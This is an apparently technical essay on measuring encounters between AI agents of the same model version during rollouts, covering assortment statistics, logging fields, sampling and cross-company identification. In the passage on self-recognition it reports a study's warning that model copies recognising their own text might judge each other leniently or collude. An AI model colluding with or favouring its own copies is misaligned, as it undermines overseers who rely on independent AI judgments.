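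F is still zero in this example because old-version and new-version customers are equally drawn to quick sellers, and so are equally likely to buy from a new-version business. The preference has changed only the new version's share of orders.

### Bergstrom's model of choice by imperfect cues

Partner choice can also create assortment, even if no router or shared account pairs agents of the same version. Bergstrom's model of imperfect labels, mentioned earlier, applies to agent versions.

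1. Every agent appears either "new" or "old" to everyone else. A share α of new-version agents and a share β of old-version agents have the correct label.
2. Everyone prefers a partner that looks new, and both partners must agree. Agents that look new therefore pair with each other, and the rest pair among themselves.
3. The share of agents that look new is L = αp + (1 − β)(1 − p).
4. A new copy looks new with probability α, and its partner is then really new with probability αp/L. It looks old with probability 1 − α, and its partner is then new with probability (1 − α)p/(1 − L).
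5. The chance that a new copy's partner is new is therefore α²p/L + (1 − α)²p/(1 − L). Subtracting the corresponding chance for an old copy and simplifying gives

F = (α + β − 1)² × p(1 − p) / [L(1 − L)]

The right-hand side is the square of the correlation between an agent's version and its label. Weak cues therefore have very little effect: a correlation of 0.2 gives an F of only 0.04. (The version of the index that Sobkowicz prints has a plus sign where the subtraction gives a minus.)

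The table shows F for three illustrative levels of accuracy.

| Correct labels | F at p = 1% | F at p = 5% | F at p = 50% | Same-version rate at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of new copies, 60% of old | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.36% |
| 90% of both | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.4% |
| 99% of both | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 4.2% |

The index F is small early in a rollout because old copies are so common. When new copies make up 5% of agents (p = 5%) and labels are 90% accurate, about two-thirds of the agents that look new are mislabelled old ones. Bergstrom notes that F reaches zero when either type is absent.

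Cues still matter when a version's share p is small, because even a low F can then make the same-version rate several times the random-mixing estimate. As p approaches zero, the rate approaches α²/(1 − β) + (1 − α)²/β times that estimate, or about 8 times when the cues are 90% accurate.

The assumption that popular partners are scarce may not hold for AI agents. In Bergstrom's model, an agent that looks old has to pair with another like it because the others reject it. But a shop's sales agent can often serve thousands of customers at once and has no reason to turn any away. If every agent can have the partner it prefers, the preferred version gains encounters from old and new agents alike, as the quick sellers did. Assortment is more plausible where capacity is limited or where each side vets the other, such as when choosing a long-term supplier.

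Agents might also use knowledge of their own version when choosing partners. Sobkowicz considers players who know their own type, so a mislabeled cooperator refuses to pair with an apparent defector, and some players end up with no partner. In an agent market, such refusals would reduce the number of encounters as well as change who meets whom.

### Do models recognise their own text?

An agent's writing style could serve as a cue if its copies recognised it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested this with 10 models. They did about as well as chance at identifying which of the 10 had written a text. When asked whether they had written a text themselves, most scored below the 90% baseline, which a model could match by always answering no if one text in ten was its own. Most rarely claimed to be the author, though GLM claimed many texts it hadn't written. In Bergstrom's model, guesses at chance level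 mean that α + β = 1, so F is zero at every share.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Panickssery and colleagues, in which models could sometimes tell their own outputs from those of humans and other models, and this ability correlated with a preference for their own text. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found instead that models picked the answer they thought best, regardless of who wrote it.

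*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement. The study tested between 13 and 21 models with six ways of presenting the text and four kinds of task. Accuracy varied substantially with the type of task and with whether a model compared two texts or judged one alone. It also depended on whether the text appeared as the user's message or as the model's own. An agent that receives a message from another company usually sees a single text, as input, so results from side-by-side comparisons may not apply to it.

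Research has confirmed that models tend to claim text as their own when they consider it good. If the new version writes better than the old one, old copies may therefore mistake its messages for their own. Both versions would then favour the new one, which would raise its share of encounters but not necessarily F.

A model's internal activity may contain more information than its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) had models summarise news articles from a set of 8,192 and compared the results with summaries by people. A simple classifier that used the models' activations (the numbers they compute while processing text) could distinguish the two kinds of summary, even for very short texts. But a company can't normally read another company's activations, and telling a model from a person is probably easier than telling a model version from its predecessor.

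An agent may also find it harder to recognise a copy than to recognise its own earlier words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* found that models check whether text in their previous turn matches what they had intended to write. An agent reading a copy's message has no such intention to compare it with.

If models did recognise copies of themselves, they might treat those copies differently. St. Amand and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to recognise its own text can make it prefer its own answers when it acts as a judge. They warn that copies might judge each other leniently or collude.

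Even a moderate preference of this kind would have a small effect on the encounter rate. Suppose each buyer's agent chooses between two sellers' bids, and the new version's share, p, is 5% among both buyers' and sellers' agents. If new-version buyers pick the new-version bid 60% of the time when the two bids come from different versions, 0.30% of purchases are between two new-version agents, compared with 0.25% if buyers have no preference.

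Explicit statements are a much simpler cue. In an experiment that Anthropic ran with its employees, a buyer's agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that they were a gift for itself, Claude. The seller's agent welcomed the sale to "a fellow Claude". It had learned this from the message, not from the style, and the exchange doesn't show that it offered better terms. Such statements may be uncommon in practice, because *The 2025 AI Agent Index* finds that most agents don't disclose by default that they are AI at all. (A later section covers how to identify an outside agent's model.)

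### What studies across owners disclose about versions

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the source of the ping-pong exchange, names the models it used. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents acting for the employees then traded the items on Slack for a week without human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, so every encounter was between agents of the same version. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

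If agents in the mixed markets had paired at random and traded equally often, a quarter of deals would have been between two Opus agents and a quarter between two Haiku agents. But participants with Opus completed about 2.07 more deals than those with Haiku. The four markets produced 782 deals, or 5.7 per participant in each market. If that average also held in the mixed markets, Opus agents made up about 59% of the parties to deals, and random pairing would make 35% of deals Opus-Opus and 17% Haiku-Haiku. The main text gives average prices for some pairings but not the number of deals for each, so it doesn't show whether F differed from zero.

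The prices suggest that agents have a reason to avoid their equals. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though some of that gap may be due to differences in the items sold. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A seller that could identify weaker buyers would gain by seeking them out, which would push F below zero.

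Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant an even deal. Customers' complaints are therefore unlikely to reveal which version the other party used.

*Magentic Marketplace* names the models it tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports each market's results under one model's name but doesn't specify whether the businesses' agents also ran that model. Depending on which models the businesses used, anywhere from none to all of the encounters were between copies. The marketplace's records wouldn't show which model an outside agent runs, because an agent registers with only a name and a description of its service.

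Moltbook is the largest of these settings. It resembles the discussion site Reddit but is meant only for AI agents, and *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that over two million registered within weeks of its launch in early 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes them as "autonomous LLM-driven agents", a description that does not identify their models or versions. The ranking in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* lists names, self-descriptions and network scores, but not models. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), agents take part mainly through a programming interface, so their owners can run any model behind an account.

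Agents on such a platform can also affect each other without choosing a partner. In a simulation for *Got a Secret?*, agents disclosed more private information after reading posts that made disclosure seem normal. In an extreme case, one agent revealed sensitive details in 27 of its 29 posts and comments. Each reading of a post is an encounter, so a few widely read accounts can be the senders in a large share of encounters. If those accounts switched to a new version, the share of encounters with a sender on that version would jump, even though almost no agents had upgraded.

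Separate accounts can have the same operator. Two of the three most central agents in the Moltbook ranking, FinallyOffline and Editor-in-Chief, describe themselves as voices of the same publication. They probably share an operator, which may well run both on the same model.

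## Measuring encounters in one's own logs

An operator that runs both agents in an encounter can look up which model version each of them used. It doesn't have to infer the same-version rate from routing rules or default settings, which can change or fail without warning. (Encounters with another company's agents need different methods, because only one end is in the operator's log.)

The measurement takes six steps:

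1. Decide what counts as an encounter.
2. Record which version served each agent's model calls.
3. Join the sender's record to the receiver's through a shared trace identifier.
4. Count the encounters for each pair of versions in a mixing matrix.
5. Calculate the new version's share p and the assortment coefficient F, the correlation between the two agents' versions.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each type of encounter.

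### Deciding what to count

An operator has to turn the definition of an encounter into a rule that a program can apply to a log, and decide how to count some cases. If a lead agent sends one message to five workers, that counts as five encounters, because five agents read it. If a network fault makes the system send a message twice but the receiver processes only one copy, that counts as one encounter. If a person rewrites an agent's draft before another agent reads it, the operator could reasonably count the exchange or leave it out.

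The choice of rule for counting encounters matters less than using the same rule throughout a rollout, because changing the rule can by itself change the measured rate. Counting both messages and pairs of agents is also useful, since one pair that exchanges many messages can make the two rates very different.

Each matrix should cover a period in which the new version's share was steady. Suppose agents mix at random all week, but the share rises from 5% to 25% halfway through. A matrix for the full week would show a share of 15% and an F of about 0.08, although F was zero on every day. This is the Wahlund effect again, caused here by pooling days instead of tenants.

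### Which model answered

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation. Its basic record, the span, describes one operation, such as a model call. Spans from the same piece of work share a trace identifier and together make up a trace. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines standard fields for recording calls to AI models, and its companion, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds fields for agents.

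| Field | Content | Use in counting encounters |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.request.model | The model name in the request | A check on the next field |
| gen_ai.response.model | The exact name of the model that answered | The endpoint's version |
| gen_ai.operation.name, with the value invoke_agent | Shows that something called an agent | Finds possible encounters |
| gen_ai.agent.id and gen_ai.agent.name | The agent's identity | Separates one pair of agents from another |
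| gen_ai.agent.version | The version of the agent, such as 1.0.0 | Not the model's version |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | The conversation or session | Can help to join records from different traces |

The responding model is the field to use for the version. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613", a dated version. If all of an operator's agents request an alias and the vendor sends 5% of those requests to a new version, the requested names are identical, so an analyst who used them would see a single version and couldn't calculate F. The requested name is also wrong when a fallback replaces an unavailable model, and it may give no information about the version when a router picks the model.

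The responding model is the more useful field, but it is more likely to be missing because OpenTelemetry only recommends recording it, while it requires software to record the requested model whenever available. Records without a responding model should go into a separate "unknown" category. If a log has 100,000 encounters with known versions, 3,100 of them between two new-version agents, and another 1,000 encounters with a version missing, the true same-version rate could be anywhere from 3.1% to 4.1%. Because same-version encounters are rare, a gap of 1% in the records leaves the rate uncertain by about a third.

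The agent's own version number is no substitute, because it may change when an engineer edits the instructions and stay the same when the vendor points an alias to a different model version.

The operator can do all of this without storing what the agents wrote. OpenTelemetry makes the fields for message text optional and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information.

The standard isn't finished. In the versions published in April 2026, OpenTelemetry marked these fields as "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. OpenTelemetry's list of the fields, *Gen AI*, now marks all the current ones as moved. Field names have also changed. For example, gen_ai.provider.name has replaced gen_ai.system. Existing recording software is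 supposed to keep its old format until a user opts in to the new one, so an operator with several systems may need to search for both.

### When the name stays the same but the model may not

Even the name of the model that responded identifies a version only if the vendor keeps the model behind that name fixed. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each of its model IDs, but that promise doesn't apply to other vendors' models or cover everything that affects the output.

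Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a deployed agent whose behaviour changed without a matching entry in its change log. The agent, Zara, conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 video job interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026 for problems such as interruptions, delays and frozen video. The models ran under fixed version names, and the firm's code repository showed three updates to the live agent that could have affected its behaviour.

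After adjusting for differences between reviewers, the researchers found that the largest jump in scores was an improvement of 0.34 standard deviations between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent logged update. They warn that a fixed name "is not a snapshot", because the vendor can change what it serves under that name.

The vendor may have changed the model silently, but the firm may instead have changed a setting outside the repository, or the mix of job candidates may have shifted. The data can't separate these causes, so the study shows only that a fixed name is weak evidence of a fixed model. The scores stayed almost level around 23 April, when the vendor publicly launched a new version. This is consistent with fixed names protecting customers from ordinary launches, but it doesn't rule out a silent update on another date.

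A silent update would make two versions look like one in a mixing matrix. If the vendor changed the model behind a name for half of all calls, chosen at random, only half of the encounters logged as same-version would be between identical models. Operators can watch for this by sending the same test prompts under each name every day and checking for sudden changes in the answers. They can also record the region and time of each call, which would help them trace a change that spread gradually.

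### Joining the two ends

Suppose a lead agent asks a worker to check a contract. With complete recording, the trace contains the lead's model calls, an invoke_agent span for the worker, and the worker's own model calls. The delegation consists of two encounters, and each needs a version from both agents:

1. For the request, the sender's version is the responding model in the lead's last call before it started the worker. The receiver's version is the responding model in the worker's first call.
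2. For the worker's report, the sender's version comes from the worker's last call, and the receiver's version comes from the lead's next call.

The invoke_agent span has its own field for the responding model, but that field holds only one value, and a worker can change version between calls. Such changes are common when a router assigns a version to each request, so taking versions from the individual model calls is safer.

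When a person or scheduled job starts an agent, that also produces an invoke_agent span. These starts aren't encounters, because no other agent wrote the input. An analyst who leaves them in and labels the human end's version "old" would add many false mixed encounters.

OpenTelemetry distinguishes agents that run in the same process as their caller from those that run as remote services. A remote agent's spans join the caller's trace only if the request carries the trace identifier. If a gateway drops the identifier, the remote agent's spans start a new trace and the encounter is missing from the matrix. Operators can estimate the loss by comparing the number of calls agents sent to a service with the number joined in the analysis.

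Files need a different approach, because the agent that writes a file and the agent that reads it may work weeks apart and in separate traces. The fields in OpenTelemetry's list can record the reader's side of the encounter by holding the identifiers of documents an agent retrieved. To record the writer's side, the operator should store the model version with the file when the agent writes it, because a later lookup would return the wrong version if the agent had since changed versions.

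### A worked matrix

The figures in this example are invented. A software company runs agents for 1,000 customers, each with its own tenant account, and assigns a new version by tenant. After a week, its log contains 100,000 encounters:

| | Receiver on new version | Receiver on old version |
|---|---|---|
| Sender on new version | 3,100 | 1,900 |
| Sender on old version | 1,900 | 93,100 |

There are 3,100 new-new encounters, 3,800 mixed ones and 93,100 old-old ones. The calculation has four steps.

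1. The 100,000 encounters have 200,000 endpoints. Each new-new encounter has two new-version endpoints and each mixed one has one, which makes 2 × 3,100 + 3,800 = 10,000. The new version's share p is therefore 10,000/200,000 = 5%.
2. The same-version rate for the new version is 3.1%. Random mixing would give 5% × 5% = 0.25%.
3. F is the difference between these two rates divided by p(1 − p), or (3.1% − 0.25%)/4.75% = 0.6.
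4. The mixed encounters provide a check. Random mixing would produce 9,500 of them, and the log has 3,800, or 40% of that number. F is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

In this log, 62% of a new-version agent's partners also run the new version, compared with 5% under random mixing.

The two mixed cells can differ. If new-version agents had sent 3,000 messages to old-version agents and received only 800 from them, the totals for new-new, mixed and old-old encounters would be the same, but the new version would make up 6.1% of senders and 3.9% of receivers, and the correlation would be about 0.62. The effect on the correlation is small here but can be much larger, so it is best to keep the direction of each message in the matrix.

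### Separate matrices for each type of encounter

An overall F of 0.6 may not describe any actual group of encounters. The company's log could consist of two very different types:

| Type of encounter | Total | New-new | Mixed | Old-old | p | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a tenant | 60,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 57,000 | 5% | 1 |
| Between tenants | 40,000 | 100 | 3,800 | 36,100 | 5% | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 3,100 | 3,800 | 93,100 | 5% | 0.6 |

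Agents meet only their own version inside a tenant and mix at random between tenants. If the share of encounters inside tenants grew to 80%, the overall F would rise to 0.8 without any change in how the company assigns versions. With separate matrices for encounters inside and between tenants, the company could see that this shift caused the rise.

The breakdown also shows which faults the rollout could have revealed. The rollout gave 3,000 chances to find a fault between two new-version agents of the same customer, but only 100 to find one between two of different customers. The total of 3,100 would mislead anyone worried about faults between customers.

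Lost records can distort F if they affect one type more than the other. Suppose a gateway drops the trace identifier in half of the encounters between tenants and in none of those within a tenant. The matrix would then contain 80,000 encounters, and the measured F would be 0.75 instead of 0.6. Encounters that cross a boundary between systems are probably the most likely to be lost this way, and they are often the least likely to be same-version.

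Operators can also usefully divide encounters by role (lead to worker, or worker to worker), by channel (live messages or files), and by client software version. But if they divide the log too finely, each type will have too few encounters for a reliable F. When the new version has a 5% share, a type with 1,000 encounters would have only two or three new-new ones under random mixing. Groups require a separate count of the runs in which every agent had the new version.

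### Sampling whole traces

Many companies store only a sample of their records to save money. How they choose the sample matters much more for encounters than for single calls.

If the company in the example keeps 10% of whole traces, and both ends of each encounter are in the same trace, it keeps about 10,000 encounters, of which about 310 are new-new. If it instead samples each record independently at 10%, it keeps both ends of only 10% × 10% = 1% of encounters, or about 1,000, of which about 31 are new-new. If the join also needs the invoke_agent span, the company must keep all three records, which happens for only 0.1% of encounters, about three of them new-new.

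The surviving pairs are still a random sample, so the estimates of p and F are right on average, though much less precise. But an analyst who thinks the log contains 10% of encounters would multiply the 31 logged new-new encounters by 10 and report 310 instead of 3,100.

Encounters recorded at only one end cause a worse error. Independent sampling leaves 18% of encounters with one record and only 1% with both. If the analysis counted each missing end as the old version, p would appear to be 2.6% instead of 5%, and F about 0.04 instead of 0.6, so strong assortment would look almost like random mixing. The analysis should count only complete pairs.

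Every system that handles a task has to make the same decision about whether to keep its trace, or the trace will be incomplete. The systems can do this by hashing the trace identifier, much as rollout software hashes a customer's key, and keeping the trace if the result falls in the lowest 10%. This doesn't help with files, because the writer and reader have separate traces and both survive only 1% of the time. If the writer's version is stored with the file, the reader's trace is enough.

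Some operators may keep every trace that involves the new version and only a tenth of the rest. Suppose each encounter in the example has its own trace. The sample would then contain all 6,900 encounters with at least one new-version agent and 9,310 old-old ones. Without a correction, p would be 31% and F would be 0.45. Counting each old-old encounter ten times restores the correct values. More generally, each encounter should be weighted by 1 divided by its chance of being in the sample.

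Such a rule is hard to apply at the start of a call, because the responding model isn't known yet. The fields that OpenTelemetry says software should supply at the start for sampling decisions include the requested model but not the responding one. A rule that looks for the new version's name would therefore miss agents that reached it through an alias. The operator can avoid this by deciding whether to keep a trace after it is complete.

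### Why encounters are not independent observations

If the company logged every encounter, 3.1% is the exact rate for that week. The company faces uncertainty when it uses this figure to predict the rate in another week, or to estimate what the rate would have been if the router had chosen different tenants.

The usual formula for the margin of error assumes independent observations. For the 60,000 encounters inside tenants, 5% of which are new-new, it gives a 95% interval of 4.8% to 5.2%. But the router made only 1,000 routing decisions, one per tenant. If each tenant has 60 internal encounters, all 60 involve the same versions, so those after the first add no information. An interval based on 1,000 independent observations runs from 3.6% to 6.4%, almost eight times as wide.

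Statisticians call the factor by which such clustering increases the variance the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of encounters in each cluster, such as a tenant or a run. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the encounters in a cluster are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In the example, m = 60 and ρ = 1, so the design effect is 60. If tenants upgraded one team at a time and ρ were only 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 59 × 0.2 = 12.8. Because the clusters are large, even this low correlation would make the 60,000 encounters equivalent to only about 4,700 independent ones, and the interval would be 4.4% to 5.6%.

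The formula assumes clusters of equal size, so a few large customers can make it greatly underestimate the design effect. Suppose 900 tenants have 100 encounters each and one has 10,000. The average is 111, which gives a design effect of 23 at ρ = 0.2. A common correction replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. That gives 1,090 instead of 111, and a design effect of about 219.

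Resampling handles unequal clusters without a formula, and it works for F as well as for the rate:

1. Make a separate mixing matrix for each tenant.
2. Draw tenants at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Add up the matrices of the tenants drawn, and calculate p, F and the same-version rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

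The operator should resample the largest unit within which versions or behaviour are linked. If the router assigns versions by tenant, that unit is the tenant, even if each tenant has thousands of runs. More days of data from the same tenants don't help much in this case, because a month's log of 1,000 tenants still contains only 1,000 assignments. If the router draws a version for each run and the runs are otherwise unrelated, the operator should resample runs.

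Each encounter between tenants belongs to two clusters, one for each tenant. One option is to weight it by the number of times the first tenant appears in the resample multiplied by the number of times the second does. This matters because the 100 new-new encounters between tenants would be reasonable evidence about how often such encounters happen if they came from 100 different pairs of customers. But if one pair produced them all, the count would fall to zero when those two customers stopped doing business with each other.

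Resampling is unreliable when very few tenants have the new version. If only one of 20 tenants has upgraded, about 36% of resamples leave it out, and F is undefined in those because they contain only one version. An interval from the remaining resamples would describe only that tenant's habits. This is less of a problem for the company in the example, which has 50 upgraded tenants. But none of its tenants ran both versions, so every resample gives F = 1 inside tenants and the interval has no width. Even with no exceptions among the 50, the true share of upgraded tenants that run both versions could be as high as about 6%.

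The study of the interview agent shows how much clustering can matter. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches of interviews before an update on 12 April with the two after it. Scores rose by 0.20 standard deviations. If each recording counted as an independent observation, the probability of a rise at least this large by chance would be 0.8%. When they clustered the recordings by batch, the probability was 29%. With only four batches, they considered neither test reliable and drew no conclusion about significance.

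### An experiment with interacting clones

Encounters in a run may be related even if the router assigned each agent's version separately, because the agents read each other's output. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction changes copies of a model. In each run of their main experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same instructions and settings had to divide a budget between five areas. Four received one private briefing about the budget and four received another.

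The copies then talked for 30 rounds. In each round, they formed random pairs within their own half of the group and exchanged six turns. Before and after the 30 rounds, every copy answered a ten-question personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget, and the researchers added up how far its scores on five traits had moved. In the control runs, the copies received the same briefings but had no conversations. The researchers did eight runs with conversations and five control runs for each of two scenarios, one about community grants and the other about a company's transition to AI.

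| Average movement in questionnaire scores | Community grants | Company transition |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with other copies | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| No conversations | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Difference | 0.917 | 0.912 |

The differences amount to about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. Zheng and colleagues tested them by treating each run as one observation and considering every way of dividing the 13 runs into groups of eight and five. Of the 1,287 divisions, only one in the first scenario and five in the second gave a difference as large as the real one (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039). The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the title emphasizes social interaction more than the evidence supports. In another set of runs, copies worked alone and made as many model calls as the interacting ones. Their scores moved by 1.45 and 1.43, and the remaining gaps of 0.23 and 0.20 could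 easily be due to chance. Much of the change may come from having a long history of any kind rather than from the other copies.

The experiment also provides rare estimates of the design effect for groups of copies. With eight copies per run, the design effect is 1 + 7ρ, and the researchers set negative values of ρ to zero. For the interacting runs, it was 1.00 in the first scenario and 1.24 in the second, compared with 1.91 and 1.30 for the runs without conversations. These estimates are rough because there were so few runs, but they don't show that conversation made the copies in a run more alike. In a rollout that assigns versions by tenant or by run, the shared version is likely to be a much stronger source of correlation than conversation.

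The choice of unit still affected some results. In the company scenario, the researchers also compared the interacting copies with copies that had neither briefings nor conversations. The p-value was 0.002 when each copy counted separately and 0.0545, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, when each run counted once. Part of this change may come from using a different test, and the comparison group had only three runs.

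Results also varied widely between models. When Zheng and colleagues tested five other models with three runs per condition, the average difference between interacting and control runs was 0.09 for GPT-4.1-mini and 3.1 for Qwen3-VL-32B. A new version may therefore respond to long conversations differently from the old one. Each run contained copies of a single model, so the experiment didn't test encounters between different models.

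One of the five comparisons also shows why every record should include the served version. For DeepSeek-V3, the model is listed as "deepseek-chat" in the log of the interacting runs and "deepseek-v4-flash" in the log of the control runs. The researchers hadn't recorded the exact versions behind these names, so they couldn't confirm that both sets of runs had used the same model.

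## Measuring encounters that cross company boundaries

When a retailer's agent deals with a supplier's agent, each company's log records only its own agent's version. Filling in a mixing matrix requires both versions, but no party that might combine them has everything it needs to do so.

| Party | Versions it knows | Pairings it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Those of its own agents | All that involve its own agents |
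| Vendor | Those of every agent it serves directly | Few, unless it also makes the agent software |
| Marketplace | Often none | All on its platform |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has "no reliable way" to link separate requests to its public interface into sessions, so it analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls individually. It could follow whole workflows only in Claude Code, its own product. Linking calls from two different customers is likely even harder.

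### Agent cards

Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its skills and how to reach it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields. None of them is for the agent's model, though some are easy to mistake for a model field.

| Field | Content | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|
| version (required) | The agent's version, such as 1.0.0 | Nothing reliable, since the model can change without it |
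| protocol_version (required) | The version of A2A | Nothing |
| provider (optional) | The organisation that provides the agent | At most a hint about the vendor |
| signatures (optional) | Cryptographic signatures of the card | Nothing, though they help to show who issued the card |

The software company Storyteq warns developers not to expect a field for model selection in its agents' cards.

Operators can add the missing information. Anyone can define an extension to A2A, and *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Identity Machines that lets an agent check a caller's model, among other things, before accepting a task. Each message also has an optional metadata field that can hold the version. The message is a better place for it than the agent card, because a router may change an agent's model version between calls.

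An operator may not know exactly which version its agent runs. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) points out that two agents that declare the alias "opus" on different days may run different models. Operators should therefore disclose the identifier behind the alias. The session logs in *Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing* (2026) recorded such identifiers. Even the identifier may not specify the build. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a request for claude-sonnet-5 returned the same name and no build number. A trading partner therefore has to trust both the operator's declaration and the vendor's promise that the weights behind the identifier stay fixed.

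### Agent identifiers

Researchers have proposed identifiers that would carry more information than A2A's card. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, which can include details about the agent. The paper suggests compiling summary statistics from these identifiers, and notes that other agents may need to see the identifiers to make risks involving several agents detectable. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Such IDs would work well for counting encounters, as long as the session uses the same version throughout.

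*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes agent IDs that include a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters, a short code that changes if the parameters change. Two agents with the same hash run the same model, even if their operators use different names for it. But a company that rents a model doesn't have its parameters, so the vendor would need to supply the hash.

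An identifier also has to mean the same thing to both companies. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Two companies' logs could each contain an "agent-17", so joining the logs requires global identifiers or a way to translate local ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an ID could link subagents to the agent that created them. This would help when a supplier's lead agent hands a negotiation to a subagent that runs on another model.

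Adoption of IDs is the main obstacle. If 20% of agents had IDs and having one was unrelated to which agents they met, both agents would have one in only 4% of encounters. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that counterparties could demand IDs before they deal with an agent, though this is harder for counterparties that also deal with ordinary software. It also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents.

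### Trace identifiers shared between companies

The trace identifiers that join records inside one company can also join records across companies. W3C's web standard *Trace Context* defines a header, traceparent, that contains a random trace identifier, which each service passes on. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* explains how AG2 sends this header with A2A calls so that the records on both sides share one identifier.

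The identifier reveals which records belong together but not which versions met. Two companies could find that out without exchanging any messages or the version behind each one:

1. The retailer divides the trace identifiers of its exchanges with the supplier into two lists, one for each version of its own agent.
2. It sends both lists to the supplier without saying which is which.
3. The supplier looks up its own agent's version for each trace and returns only the number of new-version agents in each list.
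4. The retailer fills in the four cells of the mixing matrix.

Suppose the retailer's lists contain 500 new-version and 9,500 old-version exchanges, and the supplier returns counts of 30 and 285. The same-version rate is then 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%, compared with 0.16% if the versions were independent. The supplier should refuse very short lists, because a list with a single identifier would reveal the version behind one exchange.

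The method fails if either company replaces the trace identifier at its boundary. W3C permits this because an outsider could otherwise link several requests from the same transaction, but it asks tracing vendors to do it as little as possible. It also warns that attackers can forge colliding identifiers and make a public service's monitoring data unusable. Aion's extension for A2A sends trace data only one way, with the request, and connects the records through shared logging systems, which trading partners are unlikely to have.

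If the two companies store only a sample of their traces, they also need to apply the same sampling rule to the shared identifier, as systems inside one company do.

A2A's own traceability extension goes further. According to Stephens and colleagues, it lets an agent return a log of the tools and agents it called, with those agents' logs nested inside. A customer could then see a supplier's subcontractors, which many suppliers would probably not want. The log would probably still need a field for the model version.

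### Matching text inside a vendor's logs

A vendor has one great advantage. When two copies of its new version meet, both make their calls to that vendor's model, so both ends are in its own logs or those of a cloud company that resells the model. In principle, the vendor can find these encounters by looking for one agent's output in another agent's input:

1. For each output, compute a hash of every run of, say, 12 consecutive words.
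2. Do the same for each later input from a different customer.
3. If an input shares enough hashes with an earlier output, record a probable encounter, with the version at each end.

The match disappears if the sender's software summarises or translates the text before sending it. Short messages such as "Order confirmed" are too common to match reliably. A match can also occur without the agents having met, if both quote the same standard contract or if an employee pastes one model's report into a conversation with another.

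False matches between unrelated customers tend to bring the measured F closer to zero. If 9,000 of 10,000 matches are genuine and have F = 0.2, and the other 1,000 are random pairings with versions in the same proportions, the measured F is 0.18.

Encounters with other vendors' agents cause a different error. Suppose new-version agents send 5,000 messages to other companies: 300 to agents on the same version, 2,700 to agents on the vendor's older versions, and 2,000 to other vendors' agents. The vendor can match only the 3,000 messages sent to its own agents, so it calculates that 10% went to the same version, when the true share is 6%. The count of 300 is correct, but to calculate the rate, the vendor needs an estimate of its customers' total encounters, including those with other vendors' agents.

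### Identifying a model from its text

An operator always has the messages its agent receives from a partner, and many models write differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on 10,000 responses from each of five vendors' chat models, which identified the source of 97.1% of new responses. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.4% accuracy for eight models from different families, using a simpler classifier and 799 prompts.

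Two other studies used different kinds of text. *Beyond Via* (2026) classified scientific abstracts that models had polished, and *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) classified what models wrote when given no topic. Accuracy is generally much lower within a family than between families:

| Source | What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
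| Sun and colleagues | Five vendors' chat models | 97.1% | 20% |
| Sun and colleagues | Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Sun and colleagues | Two sizes of Qwen2.5 | 63.1–85.5% | 50% |
| Modarres and colleagues | Eight families | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Modarres and colleagues | Two Llama models | 61–72% | 50% |
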